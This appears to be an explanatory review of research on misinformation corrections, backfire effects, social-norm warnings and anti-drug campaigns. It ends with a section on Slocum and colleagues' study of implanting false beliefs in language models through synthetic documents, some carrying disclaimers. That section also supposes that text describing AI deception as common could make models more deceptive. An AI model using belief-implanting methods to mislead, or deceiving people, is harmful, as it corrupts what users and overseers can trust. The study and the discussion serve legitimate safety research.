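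The people in that study may already have known some of the myths. Repetition should do the most harm when people first hear a claim from its correction. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences*, tested this in three online experiments with 1,718 participants in total. They chose six true and six false claims from a pool of 48 obscure ones, picking claims that hardly anyone in a separate group had heard before. The corrections showed only the claim, the word "FALSE" and a red cross, without giving reasons.

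A week later, participants answered questions that relied on the claims without stating them, and then rated the claims directly. Comparing their responses with those of people who had seen neither the claims nor the corrections directly tests for backfire. Both measures ran from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more agreement with the false claims.

| After a week | Reasoning: never saw the claims | Reasoning: saw only corrections | Belief: never saw the claims | Belief: saw only corrections |
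|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 5.06 | 5.40 | 4.38 | 4.39 |
| Experiment 2 | 5.01 | 4.99 | 4.29 | 3.99 |
| Experiment 3, easy side task | 5.11 | 4.74 | 4.52 | 4.02 |
| Experiment 3, hard side task | 5.11 | 5.08 | 4.52 | 4.16 |

The first experiment found a small backfire effect in reasoning but none in direct belief. The second repeated the conditions with more people and found no backfire effect. In the third, participants had to remember a pattern of dots while reading each correction. The corrections significantly reduced belief in the false claims and reasoning consistent with them when the pattern was easy, but made no significant difference when it was hard. Across the three experiments, the reasoning scores were about nine times more likely if corrections had no effect than if they had one.

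The second experiment also tested some people about a minute after they read the corrections. Their average belief in the false claims was 2.37, compared with 3.99 for those tested after a week. For true claims labeled "TRUE," the average was 5.56 after a minute and 5.71 after a week, so the benefit of a "true" label lasted while much of the benefit of a "false" label disappeared. This matches what Swire and colleagues found. A bare "false" label can therefore be harmless a week later but not very useful.

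One weakness is that the researchers separately recruited the group that never saw the claims, instead of assigning people to it at random. That group had only one session to complete, while 16% to 32% of the people who had to come back after a week did not. If those who returned were more careful readers, the corrections could have looked better than they were.

Pluviano and colleagues (2017) separately reported a backfire effect in *Misinformation lingers in memory*. A week after reading a sheet of vaccine myths and facts, participants believed more strongly than a control group that vaccines have serious side effects and cause autism, and were less willing to vaccinate a child. A follow-up with 60 parents found similar changes in belief. But frightening photographs of sick children also backfired in the 2017 study, and repeating myths couldn't have caused that.

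Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, repeated the 2017 study with 380 people in the UK, more than three times the original number. They used the same materials but measured each outcome with seven questions instead of one. They also added a sheet that listed only the myths, labeled as myths, which should have been the format most likely to backfire. None of the materials increased false beliefs or reluctance to vaccinate compared with the control group, immediately or a week later. The sheet with myths and facts reduced both false beliefs at first, but a week later the differences were no longer significant once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

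The result was the same in separate analyses of only parents, only people with stronger doubts about vaccines, and only answers to the original questions. With about 75 people per group, the study could still have missed a small effect, as well as any small benefit of listing the myths alone.

None of these studies identifies a condition that reliably produces familiarity backfire. Swire and colleagues saw no backfire in older adults even with repeated claims, so older adults who read several warnings are no longer a strong candidate. Ecker and colleagues also cite earlier work in which several retractions reduced reliance on misinformation more than a single retraction did. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* reports no familiarity backfire, even after a week, when people first learned of a possible cause of an event by reading that it was not the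 cause.

That study did find one exception: when the situation made people skeptical of the correction, their written answers showed a backfire effect, although their ratings did not. For instance, a reader who distrusts local government might become suspicious when a city spokesperson denies something nobody had mentioned. This seems plausible, but the reader would be responding to the motive for the denial, and familiarity would matter little.

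Many of the failed replications share authors, especially Ecker, Lewandowsky and Swire-Thompson, so they aren't fully independent. But these researchers had no obvious stake in disproving the effect. Lewandowsky had earlier advised people to avoid mentioning myths when correcting them, and changed his view after the experiments failed to find harm. The researchers also preregistered their analysis plans for the second and third experiments on new claims.

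### How inconsistent answers can look like backfire

People don't always answer a question the same way twice, so a random increase in misconceptions can look like an effect of the correction. In the 2023 vaccine experiment, the control group read about medical errors and safer healthcare, with nothing about vaccines, yet 20% of them expressed stronger misconceptions about vaccines than they had a few minutes earlier. Among people who read the vaccine myths and facts, the figure was 5%. Without the control group, someone could easily have mistaken a figure of 20% for evidence that a correction had backfired for some readers.

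A calculation with invented numbers shows how large this problem can be. Suppose a correction lowers everyone's belief by exactly one point on a ten-point scale, but each answer also varies randomly, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The difference between a person's answers before and after the correction has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, because both answers vary. About 32% of people will seem to believe the claim more after the correction, although it worked equally well for everyone. If the researchers average seven questions whose errors are unrelated, the figure falls to about 11%.

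Selecting people by their first answer creates a related problem, regression to the mean. People who happen to give an unusually low rating the first time will tend to give a higher one the next time, whatever they read in between. A control group would show the same rise.

In their 2020 review, *Searching for the Backfire Effect*, Briony Swire-Thompson, Joseph DeGutis and David Lazer argued that such problems explain many reported cases. According to *Recalling fake news during real news corrections can impair or enhance memory*, they concluded that familiarity backfire is not robust and often results from unreliable measures and from before-and-after studies without a control group. They also observed that most studies reporting backfire measured belief with a single question. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* discusses this criticism in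 relation to its own results.

*Backfire effects after correcting misinformation are strongly associated with reliability* (Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, 2022) compared corrections with a control group that received none. It found a strong association between how much a correction seemed to backfire and how inconsistently people rated the claim being corrected.

Random error can't fully explain the flyer study or the 2017 vaccine study, because both compared group averages, and unreliable answers are as likely to make a correction look helpful as harmful in such a comparison. But with only a few dozen people per group, a large difference can arise by chance, and editors and readers are more likely to notice it when it is surprising. A larger study with better measures did not find the same difference, which is good evidence that it was at least partly due to chance.

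### Corrections that challenge a worldview

A different claim is that a correction strengthens belief in a myth by threatening something the reader cares about. Swire-Thompson and colleagues call this the worldview backfire effect. It depends on the reader having a belief to defend, so in theory it could happen even if the correction never repeated the myth.

The best-known evidence comes from Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, who reported in 2010 that correcting the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion made conservatives more likely to believe it. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter, 2019) tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 participants and reported that none produced this backfire effect. *The Backfire Effect* (Sippitt, 2019), a briefing for fact-checkers, reviewed seven major studies and concluded that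 backfire may happen in some cases but is rare. Nyhan later wrote an article titled *Why the backfire effect does not explain the durability of political misperceptions*.

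## Which ways of correcting people work best

Fact-checkers have argued over whether a correction should state the truth before the myth, after it, or both. In experiments, the order has made little difference. The content of the correction has mattered more, especially whether it says what is true as well as what is false.

*Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021) tested corrections, including one for the myth that alcohol promotes sleep. The table shows how each main format could correct that myth.

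| Format | Example |
|---|---|
| Bare label | Alcohol promotes sleep. FALSE. |
| Warning beforehand | Some of the health claims you are about to read are wrong, and people often keep relying on a claim after learning that it is wrong. |
| Myth, then fact | It is a myth that alcohol promotes sleep. Alcohol disturbs sleep. |
| Fact, then myth | Alcohol disturbs sleep. It is a myth that alcohol promotes sleep. |
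| Truth sandwich | Alcohol disturbs sleep. It is a myth that alcohol promotes sleep. People who drink before bed wake up more often. |
| Facts only | Alcohol disturbs sleep. |
| Refutation with reasons | It is a myth that alcohol promotes sleep. The myth is convincing because a drink can help people fall asleep, but their sleep is then shallower and they wake during the night. |
| Prebunking | Advertisers often mention a product's immediate benefit and leave out what happens later. Watch for this trick in claims about sleep. |

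These formats overlap. A refutation can put the myth first or last, and a warning can come before any of the others. Experiments that change order and content together are therefore hard to interpret.

### Warnings, replacements and reasons

A bare retraction is hard to improve. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010), in *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation*, list earlier attempts that failed. Researchers had worded the retraction more directly, repeated it, moved it next to the false claim, explained why the claim had seemed true at first, and told people to read carefully. Only two things had reliably helped: a replacement for the false claim, as in the fire story, and suspicion about the claim's source.

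Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang then tested warnings. They had 125 students read 14 short messages about a minibus accident. The fourth message said that the passengers were elderly people on their way back to a nursing home. In four of the five groups, a later message said that the passengers were not elderly, and for one of these groups it added that they were college hockey players returning from a victory party.

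Two other groups read a warning before the story. One read a general warning that reported facts sometimes go unchecked. The other read a specific warning that described the continued influence effect and gave two examples. After a 15-minute distraction, the students answered questions such as why it had been hard to get people out of the bus. The researchers counted the answers that relied on the passengers being old.

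| What students read | Average references to elderly passengers (maximum 20) |
|---|---|
| No retraction | 5.06 |
| Retraction only | 4.04 |
| General warning and retraction | 3.36 |
| Specific warning and retraction | 2.12 |
| Retraction with replacement (hockey players) | 2.22 |

The bare retraction reduced these references by a fifth, which was not statistically significant. The specific warning and the replacement each reduced them by more than half. The general warning did significantly better than the bare retraction only among students who remembered the retraction.

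In a second experiment, 42 students received both the specific warning and the replacement. They averaged 1.04 references to the false claim that the passengers were old, and 17 of them still used it at least once. Students who read from the start that the passengers were young never mentioned old age, so those references must come from the retracted claim.

The specific warning told students almost exactly what the researchers were measuring, and the students took the test in the same session. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang think the warning made students check their memories more carefully as they answered. If so, the warning would presumably stop helping once people forgot it or no longer saw why it applied.

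The evidence for giving reasons is not clear-cut. According to *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, earlier studies show that refutations work better than bare retractions and up-front warnings, and that long refutations work better than short ones. Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues also cite Walter and Tukachinsky's meta-analysis as evidence that refutations work better than bare retractions. But a refutation usually includes both an explanation of the error and a replacement fact, so these comparisons don't show which of the two helps.

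Explaining the error has worked poorly on its own. It is on the list of failed attempts above, and in the fire story, people who learned that the claim had been a mistake used it more often than people who read a plain correction. The replacement fact probably accounts for most of a correction's effect, at least when people need it to explain an event.

### How the Debunking Handbook changed its advice

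The *Debunking Handbook*, a free guide for people who correct misinformation, took the familiarity backfire effect as established in its first edition. In *The Debunking Handbook Part 2*, Cook and Lewandowsky (2011) advised writers to leave the myth out if they could, and otherwise to begin with the facts and keep the myth out of the headline. As evidence, they described the flu vaccine flyer but cited the study of older adults' memory for health claims, which did not test a flyer.

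*The Debunking Handbook 2020*, by Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues, reversed much of this advice. Its 22 authors included Colleen Seifert, who had run the fire experiments, and Jason Reifler, who had helped report the backfire effect among conservatives. They concluded that backfire is rare and that fear of it is no reason to avoid correcting a myth. They recommended stating the myth once, directly before the correction, because this helps people update their beliefs.

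They recommend a version of the truth sandwich, in which the writer states the fact, warns that a myth is coming, states the myth, explains how it misleads, and repeats the fact. The correct explanation should account for as much as the myth did without being more complicated. They also tell writers not to rely on just saying that a claim is untrue.

They still saw no point in publicly correcting a myth that hardly anyone has heard, such as the claim that earwax can dissolve concrete. They also still preferred to start with the fact when it is short and memorable. Their aim in 2011 was to make the fact more familiar than the myth, but in 2020 it was to let the writer set the terms of the discussion, for example by starting a message about a vaccine with its safety record rather than a rumor.

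That reason is plausible, but it doesn't show that people end up with more accurate beliefs. According to Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, nobody had compared the competing orders in controlled conditions. Four of the handbook's authors worked on their study, which appeared the following year.

### Does the order matter?

In the first of the study's four experiments, 588 Americans read an article that made the causes of global warming look disputed. They then read a correction of about 560 words that put the myths first, put the facts first, or gave only the facts. The three groups ended up with similar views on climate change, except in their estimates of the percentage of climate scientists who agree that humans are causing global warming. The correction gave this figure as 97%. The average estimate was 77% among people who read the myths first, 89% among those who read the facts first,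 and 88% among those who read only the facts.

The researchers gave this gap little weight because it came from a single question. They tried to repeat the finding with 1,002 people taking an online course about climate science denial. Each person watched two lectures that began with a myth and two that began with a fact, and the order made no difference. But these lectures covered other subjects, such as whether the sun is causing the warming, so the experiment didn't retest the 12-point gap. There was also little room for improvement, because the average knowledge score was already 4.31 out of 5 before the lectures. It rose to 4.56 afterward.

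The last two experiments used corrections of about 65 words on subjects including alcohol, the brain and flu, with some myths left uncorrected for comparison. Ninety-nine online workers took the test immediately, and 197 students took it one or three weeks later. Every format reduced belief in the myths at every delay. After a delay, the myth-first format worked slightly better than the fact-first format, and leaving out the myth worked no better than stating it first.

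The difference between formats was small compared with the benefit of any correction. In the delayed experiment, the largest difference between formats had an effect size of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect size was 0.28 when the comparison included uncorrected myths.

Myth-first corrections had a small advantage, perhaps because reading the myth first helps people notice that the correction conflicts with it, or perhaps because people remember best what they read last. The fact-first version ended with the myth, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

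Unexpectedly, students who read only corrected myths about a subject later gave lower ratings to true claims about it than to true claims about a subject they had read nothing about. They may have inferred that most claims on the subject were false. Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues caution that the lower ratings could be a side effect of testing closely related claims together.

A truth sandwich might still have an advantage, because it puts facts both first and last. Swire-Thompson, Butler and Rapp (2025), in *The truth sandwich format does not enhance the correction of misinformation*, tested this with 1,046 people and a set of myths about cancer. They compared the sandwich with a refutation that stated the myth before the facts. According to their *Supplementary Materials for Truth Sandwich*, the two versions contained the same paragraphs, with the first two swapped. For the myth that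 sharks don't get cancer, the sandwich began with a biologist's evidence that they do, while the other version began with the myth and its origin in a 1992 book.

Both versions were highly effective, and neither did better immediately or after two weeks. The same was true among people who favored alternative medicine, who are especially likely to believe cancer myths. Because the two versions had identical content, this is a cleaner test of the effect of order than most. An earlier study, *Debunking nutrition myths* (König, 2023), found that truth sandwiches reduced agreement with a range of nutrition myths, which fits the newer result but doesn't show that the sandwich is better than other formats.

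The truth sandwich format may have other benefits. *Beyond Belief Correction* (2024) reports that its readers viewed the fact-checkers' intentions more favorably and were the least resistant to reading more fact-checks. But the paper suggests that a more conventional fact-check may be better when the main goal is to correct a false belief.

### Before, during or after the claim

Corrections can also appear at different times. In *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021) asked 2,683 people to rate the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false headlines. Some people saw the label "true" or "false" just before each headline, some alongside it, and some just after rating it. A control group saw no labels. A week later, everyone rated the headlines again without labels.

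Labels shown after the headline reduced mistakes by 25% compared with the control group, and labels shown alongside it reduced them by 9%. Labels shown before it had no consistent effect, increasing mistakes by 7% in one experiment and reducing them by 6% in the other.

Much of the advantage of labeling headlines after people read them came from the true headlines. For false headlines, a label shown afterwards lowered belief by 0.12 points on a four-point scale, while a label shown alongside the headline lowered it by 0.08, and that difference was not statistically significant. Labels shown before the headline did significantly worse than either.

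Brashier and colleagues think a label works as feedback when people have already judged the headline. Someone who has just rated a false headline as accurate may be surprised by the label and remember it better. Someone who sees the "false" label first may pay little attention to the headline and never connect the two. The researchers acknowledge that the advantage of labeling afterward could shrink on social media, where people often scroll past headlines without judging them.

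Differences between the two experiments may explain why early labels did poorly on headlines when a warning before the story worked well in the minibus experiment. The minibus warning explained a specific mental error, and a retraction still came later in the story. The headline labels were single words, repeated 36 times, and the test came a week later instead of in the same session. Even a stronger early label may not have a lasting effect. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* reports that fake-news warnings shown before false political headlines helped only briefly.

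Brashier and colleagues call their early labels prebunking, but the word usually refers to showing people a misleading technique and explaining what is wrong with it, so that they can recognize it later. This is also called inoculation. In an example from Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues, people learned that the tobacco industry used "fake experts" in the 1960s to make the harms of smoking seem disputed. They were then harder to persuade with the same technique about climate change.

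In this example, the lesson about tobacco didn't need to include a false claim about the climate, and it could also help people resist claims that nobody has made yet. *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* adds a practical reason for prebunking. Fact-checks tend to spread more slowly on social media than the misinformation they correct.

However, a direct correction seems to work better on a claim that people have already read. *A Comparison of Prebunking and Debunking Interventions for Implied versus Explicit Misinformation* found that both approaches reduced reliance on misinformation, but that correcting it afterwards was generally more effective. We would expect this when only the correction can address the exact claim. The result doesn't settle which approach is more useful against many different claims, where writing a separate correction for each would take far more work.

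### "Not guilty" and "innocent"

The wording of a correction can also affect what people remember. The sentence "Jim is not guilty" contains an idea, that Jim is guilty, and a word that rejects it, "not." If people store the two separately, they may later remember the idea and forget the "not." But they may instead store the sentence as "Jim is innocent," which has no "not" to forget.

Mayo, Schul and Burnstein (2004), in *"I am not guilty" vs "I am innocent"*, argued that people do both, depending on whether a clear opposite comes to mind. They tested this in Hebrew, which puts a separate word for "not" before the trait. Half of the traits in their main experiment had a ready opposite, as warm and cold do, while the others, such as responsible and romantic, did not. Hebrew speakers had tried to name opposites in a separate test.

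Each of the 224 students saw one kind of trait. They read descriptions such as "Tom is not a tidy person" and judged whether the behavior that followed fit the description. When the trait had a ready opposite, they recognized behaviors that fit the negated description faster than behaviors that contradicted it. When the trait had no ready opposite, they recognized the contradicting behaviors faster. Students who read that someone was not romantic, for example, seemed to think first of romantic acts.

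After five minutes of word puzzles, the students took an unexpected memory test. They saw each person's name and behaviors and had to give the original description.

| | Trait with a ready opposite | Trait without one |
|---|---|---|
| Negated description remembered with the right meaning | 83% | 62% |
| Negated description remembered without the "not" | 14% | 38% |
| Positive description remembered with the right meaning | 91% | 93% |

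The last row helps rule out the possibility that traits without a ready opposite were harder to remember in general, since students recalled them just as well when the description was positive. For these traits, students dropped a "not" in 38% of cases but added one to a positive description in only 6%.

For some students, a red background replaced the word "not" to show that a description was incorrect, which is closer to a "false" label than to an ordinary negated sentence. These students lost the negation in 30% of cases when the trait had no ready opposite and in 19% when it did, compared with 45% and 10% with the word "not." The visual label reduced the problem for traits with no ready opposite, but people still often lost the negation.

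The experiment used brief descriptions of fictional people, so its percentages won't transfer directly to vaccine myths. But it does suggest why a replacement fact might help even when there is no event to explain. Readers can forget the "doesn't" in "alcohol doesn't promote sleep," but that can't happen with "alcohol disturbs sleep" because it contains no negation. Many myths can't be reworded this way. The opposite of "vaccines cause autism" is only that they don't, so a writer would have to find another true statement for readers to remember, such as what is known about autism's actual causes.

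The writer doesn't necessarily have to leave the myth out. In the experiments by Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, the facts-only version turned every myth into a positive statement, yet it did no better than stating the myth and then correcting it. Both versions contained the same explanation of what is true, which may have been enough to correct people's beliefs.

### How quickly corrections fade

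The evidence of rapid fading is clearest in the experiments on obscure claims, where a bare "FALSE" label lost much of its benefit within a week. Corrections with explanations seem to last longer. The 65-word corrections still reduced belief after three weeks, and Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues say that detailed refutations help keep people from returning to their earlier beliefs. But the studies used different myths and people, so some of the apparent advantage over labels may not come from the explanations. The sheet of vaccine myths and facts in the earlier replication also gave reasons, but its benefit was no longer statistically significant after a week.

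Even in the three-week study, it is hard to tell how fast the corrections faded. Students tested after three weeks believed the myths more than a separate group tested after one week. This increase did not differ significantly across formats, one of which was no correction at all, so some of the increase could reflect differences between the two groups of students.

The cancer study found clearer signs of fading. Both the truth sandwich and the myth-first refutation still reduced belief after two weeks, but less than they had immediately. Among the third of participants most favorable to alternative medicine, the corrections still lowered direct belief in the myths after two weeks, but no longer reliably changed answers to questions that depended on the myths without stating them.

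## Park signs and anti-drug advertisements: warnings about conduct

Most of the correction experiments described so far measured what people believed, but developers who write safety data want to change what a model does. Psychologists have much less evidence about conduct. *What do we study when we study misinformation?* (Murphy, de Saint Laurent and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 759 studies that showed people misinformation about real-world subjects. Of these, 78% measured belief and under 2% measured actual behavior, which was nearly always online behavior such as sharing an article. The only study of offline behavior recorded how fast people tapped keys. None measured whether people got vaccinated or how they voted, although papers on misinformation often give such outcomes as the reason to worry about it.

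Campaigns against theft, drugs and smoking provide more direct evidence. They usually aim to stop people from doing something, whether or not they hold a false belief. Campaigners also often mention how many people do it, which may weaken the campaign.

### What people do and what they approve of

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of social norm. A descriptive norm is what people commonly do, and an injunctive norm is what people commonly approve or disapprove of. On a road where most drivers speed, speeding is the descriptive norm even if they all think it is wrong.

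Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006), in *Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, explain that the two kinds of norm motivate people differently. What other people do is evidence of what works, so copying them is often a sensible shortcut. People can judge which actions will bring praise or blame by what others approve of. The researchers also argue that a norm affects people's behavior only when they are paying attention to it.

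Campaigners who want to show that a problem is urgent tend to describe it as widespread. For example, supporters of a crackdown on tax cheating in the US called the cheating "rampant." Cialdini and colleagues warn that this description presents cheating as normal as well as wrong.

### Four signs in the Petrified Forest

Some visitors to Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona take home pieces of its fossilized wood. When Cialdini and colleagues began their study, prominent signs in the park said that thieves were removing 14 tons of it a year, mostly in small pieces. The researchers put up their own signs at the start of three paths and laid 20 pieces of wood at marked spots along each one. After two hours, a researcher counted the missing pieces, replaced them and changed the sign. The experiment ran over five weeks and included 2,655 visitors.

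| Wording of the sign | Type of norm | Pieces taken | Theft rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Please don't remove the petrified wood from the park" | Injunctive | 5 of 300 | 1.67% |
| "Please leave petrified wood in the park" | Injunctive | 16 of 300 | 5.33% |
| "Many past visitors have removed the petrified wood from the park" | Descriptive | 19 of 240 | 7.92% |
| "The vast majority of past visitors have left the petrified wood" | Descriptive | 15 of 300 | 5.00% |

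The theft rate under the sign about past thefts was nearly five times the rate under "Please don't remove" and significantly higher than the rate for the other three signs combined. But the rates under the two descriptive signs, 7.92% and 5.00%, did not differ by a statistically significant amount. The evidence that a direct prohibition works is therefore stronger than the evidence that mentioning other thieves does harm.

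"Please don't remove" also did significantly better than "Please leave." People often forget the "not" in a description, but visitors read the sign just before they had a chance to steal, so they had little time to forget it. Cialdini and colleagues think people pay more attention to negative wording. The pictures could also have contributed, because the "Please don't remove" sign showed a visitor stealing wood with a red prohibition symbol over his hand, while the "Please leave" sign showed a visitor photographing the wood.

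Visitors took only 55 pieces in total, and judging by the piece counts, each sign was up for only about five two-hour periods. The statistical tests treated each piece as a separate observation, but one family could have taken several, which would make the results less certain than they look.

The paper also reports no condition without a sign, so it can't show that any of the signs increased theft. Some retellings claim that one did. For example, the caption to a Macmillan textbook figure, *Sign used in a field experiment in Petrified Forest National Park*, cites a 2003 work by Cialdini and states that visitors took more wood with the sign than without it. A separate experiment, *Reducing and understanding petrified wood theft at Petrified Forest National Park*, found a theft rate of 2.1% in its control condition. That is lower than the rate under three of the four signs, but a control from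 a different experiment is not a reliable baseline.

Patricia Winter, who also worked on the petrified wood study, ran a similar experiment in California that did include a comparison without signs. She tested signs meant to keep hikers on the trails among giant sequoias. *The impact of normative message types on off-trail hiking* reports that a negatively worded injunctive sign worked best. According to a guide to trail signs from the Land and Water Partnership, 5% of hikers left the trail when a sign asked them not to, 18.7% when a sign mentioned that many past visitors had done so, and 30.9% when there was no sign. Mentioning other people's bad behavior was much less effective than a direct request but more effective than no sign. The same could be true of the petrified wood signs.

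The Petrified Forest's managers kept their signs despite the experiment's results, because visitors had told rangers that learning about the thefts would make them less likely to steal. But people may be poor judges of what influences them. In Nolan, Schultz and colleagues' *Normative Social Influence is Underdetected*, 810 Californians rated other people's behavior as the least important reason for their own decisions about saving energy. Yet their beliefs about what others did predicted their own behavior better than the other beliefs in the survey.

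The park later found that its warnings had exaggerated the problem. According to Arizona Public Radio (2018), park staff tracked down about 200 old photographs, some from the 1880s, and took new ones from the same spots. The wood had hardly changed, so the park took down the signs about rampant theft. CBS News' *On The Trail* reports that the park now thanks visitors for "doing the right thing." Cialdini and colleagues had pointed out that fewer than 5% of visitors took wood, so the park could have presented thieves as a small minority all along.

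### The anti-drug campaign

The US government spent nearly $1 billion on the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign between 1998 and 2004. Some advertisements taught young people how to refuse drugs, some promoted the benefits of avoiding them, and others showed the harm that drugs can do (Hornik and Jacobsohn, *The Best Laid Plans*, 2009). In late 2002, the campaign began to focus on the harms of marijuana. It aimed for young people to see an average of 2.5 advertisements a week.

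Hornik, Jacobsohn and colleagues (2008) evaluated the campaign by interviewing a nationally representative sample of people aged 9 to 18 at home, with 8,117 in the first of four rounds and 5,126 in the last. The interviewers played recent advertisements on a laptop and asked how often the young people had seen or heard them. The researchers then tested whether, among those who had never used marijuana, the amount of advertising recalled was related to attitudes at that interview and to attitudes and marijuana use at the next one, a year or more later. They adjusted for many other differences, including school performance, family life and close friends' marijuana use.

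Most of the analyses found no effect, but results from some of the later interviews suggested harm. Among young people who had recalled fewer than four anti-drug advertisements a month, 82.3% said at the next interview that they would definitely not use marijuana in the coming year, compared with 78.4% of those who had recalled 12 or more.

Orwin, Cadell and colleagues' *Evaluation of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign* (2006), the official report to the government's drug research institute, lists 60 associations between advertising and what young people reported at a later interview. Ten were statistically significant, and all ten were unfavorable to the campaign. If the advertisements had no effect and the tests were independent, about three would be significant by chance, and they would be unlikely to all point the same way. The tests overlap substantially, so this comparison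 is rough, but chance alone seems an unlikely explanation.

The evidence that the campaign led anyone to start using marijuana is much weaker. Only one of the ten results concerned starting, and it covered only those who recalled advertisements in the first half of 2003. Across all the rounds, there was no significant link between recalling advertisements and starting. The 2003 result also depended partly on an unusually low rate of starting among people who recalled the fewest advertisements, and the evaluators could not explain that low rate.

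### Did the advertisements make drug use seem normal?

Orwin and colleagues suggest that the advertisements also unintentionally conveyed that many teenagers use marijuana, since the government would otherwise not need to keep warning them about it. A viewer who draws that conclusion may come to see marijuana as more acceptable and eventually try it. The campaign's planners had proposed telling young people that most of their peers did not use drugs, but very few of the advertisements before mid-2003 did so.

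The survey results fit this explanation. Among people who recalled fewer than one of the campaign's television advertisements a month, 62.7% said at the next interview that few other kids regularly used marijuana, compared with 53.5% of those who recalled 12 or more. Beliefs about peers also predicted behavior. Of those who thought at least some of their peers used marijuana regularly, 21% had started using it a year later, compared with 9% of those who thought few or none did.

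But this doesn't establish that the belief caused the behavior. Teenagers whose friends use marijuana will tend to give higher estimates and will also have more opportunities to try it. The link between advertising and belief is uncertain too, because nobody assigned young people to see more or fewer advertisements. Those who already thought about drugs a lot may have noticed or remembered more of the advertisements. *Peer substance use overestimation among French university students*, a survey with the same problem, found that students who recalled many cannabis campaigns were more likely to overestimate how many of their peers used cannabis.

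Hornik and Jacobsohn present the message about peers as one possible mechanism. In their grant proposal, posted on Grantome, the researchers also planned to test whether the advertisements had strengthened beliefs in the benefits of marijuana. They planned to examine whether the effects depended on how convincing or exaggerated viewers found the advertisements, and on what viewers later told other people about drugs.

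Some researchers think the campaign did better than the official evaluation suggests. Scheier (2011) points to more detailed analyses with more favorable results. The review *Health education interventions to reduce cannabis and tobacco smoking-related harms* summarizes a study of 2,993 adolescents in which those who rated the advertisements more highly later used less cannabis. That association was significant only among those who had already used cannabis, and people who like an anti-drug advertisement may already be more inclined to cut down.

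Cialdini and colleagues list other programs that seem to have gone wrong in a similar way. After a university program in which young women described their own eating disorders, participants had more symptoms than before. In another, junior high school students practiced refusing classmates who kept urging them to drink, and came away believing that drinking was more common than they had thought. The second case supports only the first step of the explanation, because it concerns the students' beliefs about their peers rather than how much they drank.

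### Campaigns that seem to have worked

Warning people about a behavior doesn't always encourage it. The US Food and Drug Administration's campaign The Real Cost advertised the harms of smoking. *Association Between The Real Cost Media Campaign and Smoking Initiation Among Youths* estimates that the campaign prevented about 350,000 Americans aged 11 to 18 from starting to smoke between 2014 and 2016. *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* notes that earlier studies of antismoking campaigns had generally found favorable results, though most either surveyed people only once or didn't account for participants who dropped out.

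The anti-drug campaign may have improved after it changed its approach. Michael Slater and colleagues studied a rebranded version that linked avoiding marijuana with independence and personal goals. In a passage quoted by Drug Policy Facts, they report that young people who had seen more of it were less likely to start using marijuana, and that they saw no sign of the harm the earlier version may have caused.

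These studies also rely on associations, so they share some weaknesses with the evaluation that found harm. But they are evidence against the idea that advertisements about harm inevitably make a behavior seem normal. If Orwin and colleagues are right about marijuana, the effect probably depends on what viewers already believe about their peers and whether an advertisement changes that belief.

### When "common" and "wrong" conflict

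The park experiments mostly tested the two kinds of norm on separate signs. Safety writing often combines them, as the park's original signs did. Telling readers that a behavior is both common and wrong gives them a reason to copy it and a reason to avoid it. The combined text could reduce the behavior compared with no text, as the sign about past hikers apparently did, but reduce it less than condemnation alone would.

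The same conflict could arise in training data. An article might condemn deception by AI systems while describing it as what such systems usually do. If a model learns more from the claim about frequency than from the condemnation, the article could make the model more likely to deceive. Researchers could test this by keeping the condemnation the same and changing only how common the article makes the behavior seem.

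## Warning labels on false documents and insecure code

The most direct way to study warning-framed data is to put warnings on training text and see what the model does afterward. Slocum and colleagues had shown that synthetic documents can make a model believe false claims. To find out whether the method would still work on a model that could tell the documents were false, they began every document with a statement that it was false.

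### Disclaimers on false documents

Slocum and colleagues sorted 24 invented claims into four classes by how hard they expected each claim to be to implant. Two classes concern news events and depend on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends.

| Class | Claims | Example | Conflict with what the model already knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic science or history |
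| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Sounds plausible but contradicts technical knowledge |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Contradicts news in the training data |
| After the cutoff | 5 | President Trump dropped his April 2025 tariff plan within days | Contradicts nothing in the training data |

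These classes are rough, because the egregious claims include both the idea that Western intelligence agencies faked the Berlin Wall and the advice to bake cakes at 450°F, which many people might accept.

The shorter of the two main disclaimers described the text as a "synthetic document inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false." The longer one also summarized the false story and identified its untrue parts. Both weakened the model's belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on the other three classes.

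A more obvious warning, "this is a fake document from Makebelievistan," also reduced belief only in egregious claims. The researchers then switched from documents to chats, in case a model is more critical of its training data in that format. They put the label at the start of either the user's message or the assistant's reply. It again reduced belief only in egregious claims, and slightly more when it was in the user's message.

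When the researchers asked models whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily spotted the disclaimer and recognized that the documents were false. Slocum and colleagues suggest that models either don't use this ability during training or use it and absorb the content anyway. The students in the warehouse fire experiments also remembered a correction and kept using the corrected claim, but they had a chance to think about the correction as they read it. Next-token training has no separate step for judging whether a document is reliable.

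The disclaimers may also have added little information. Llama 3.3 70B, the open Meta model the researchers used for most of their experiments, learned from the unlabeled documents even though it already rated most of them as looking highly machine-written, often nearly as much so as the labeled ones.

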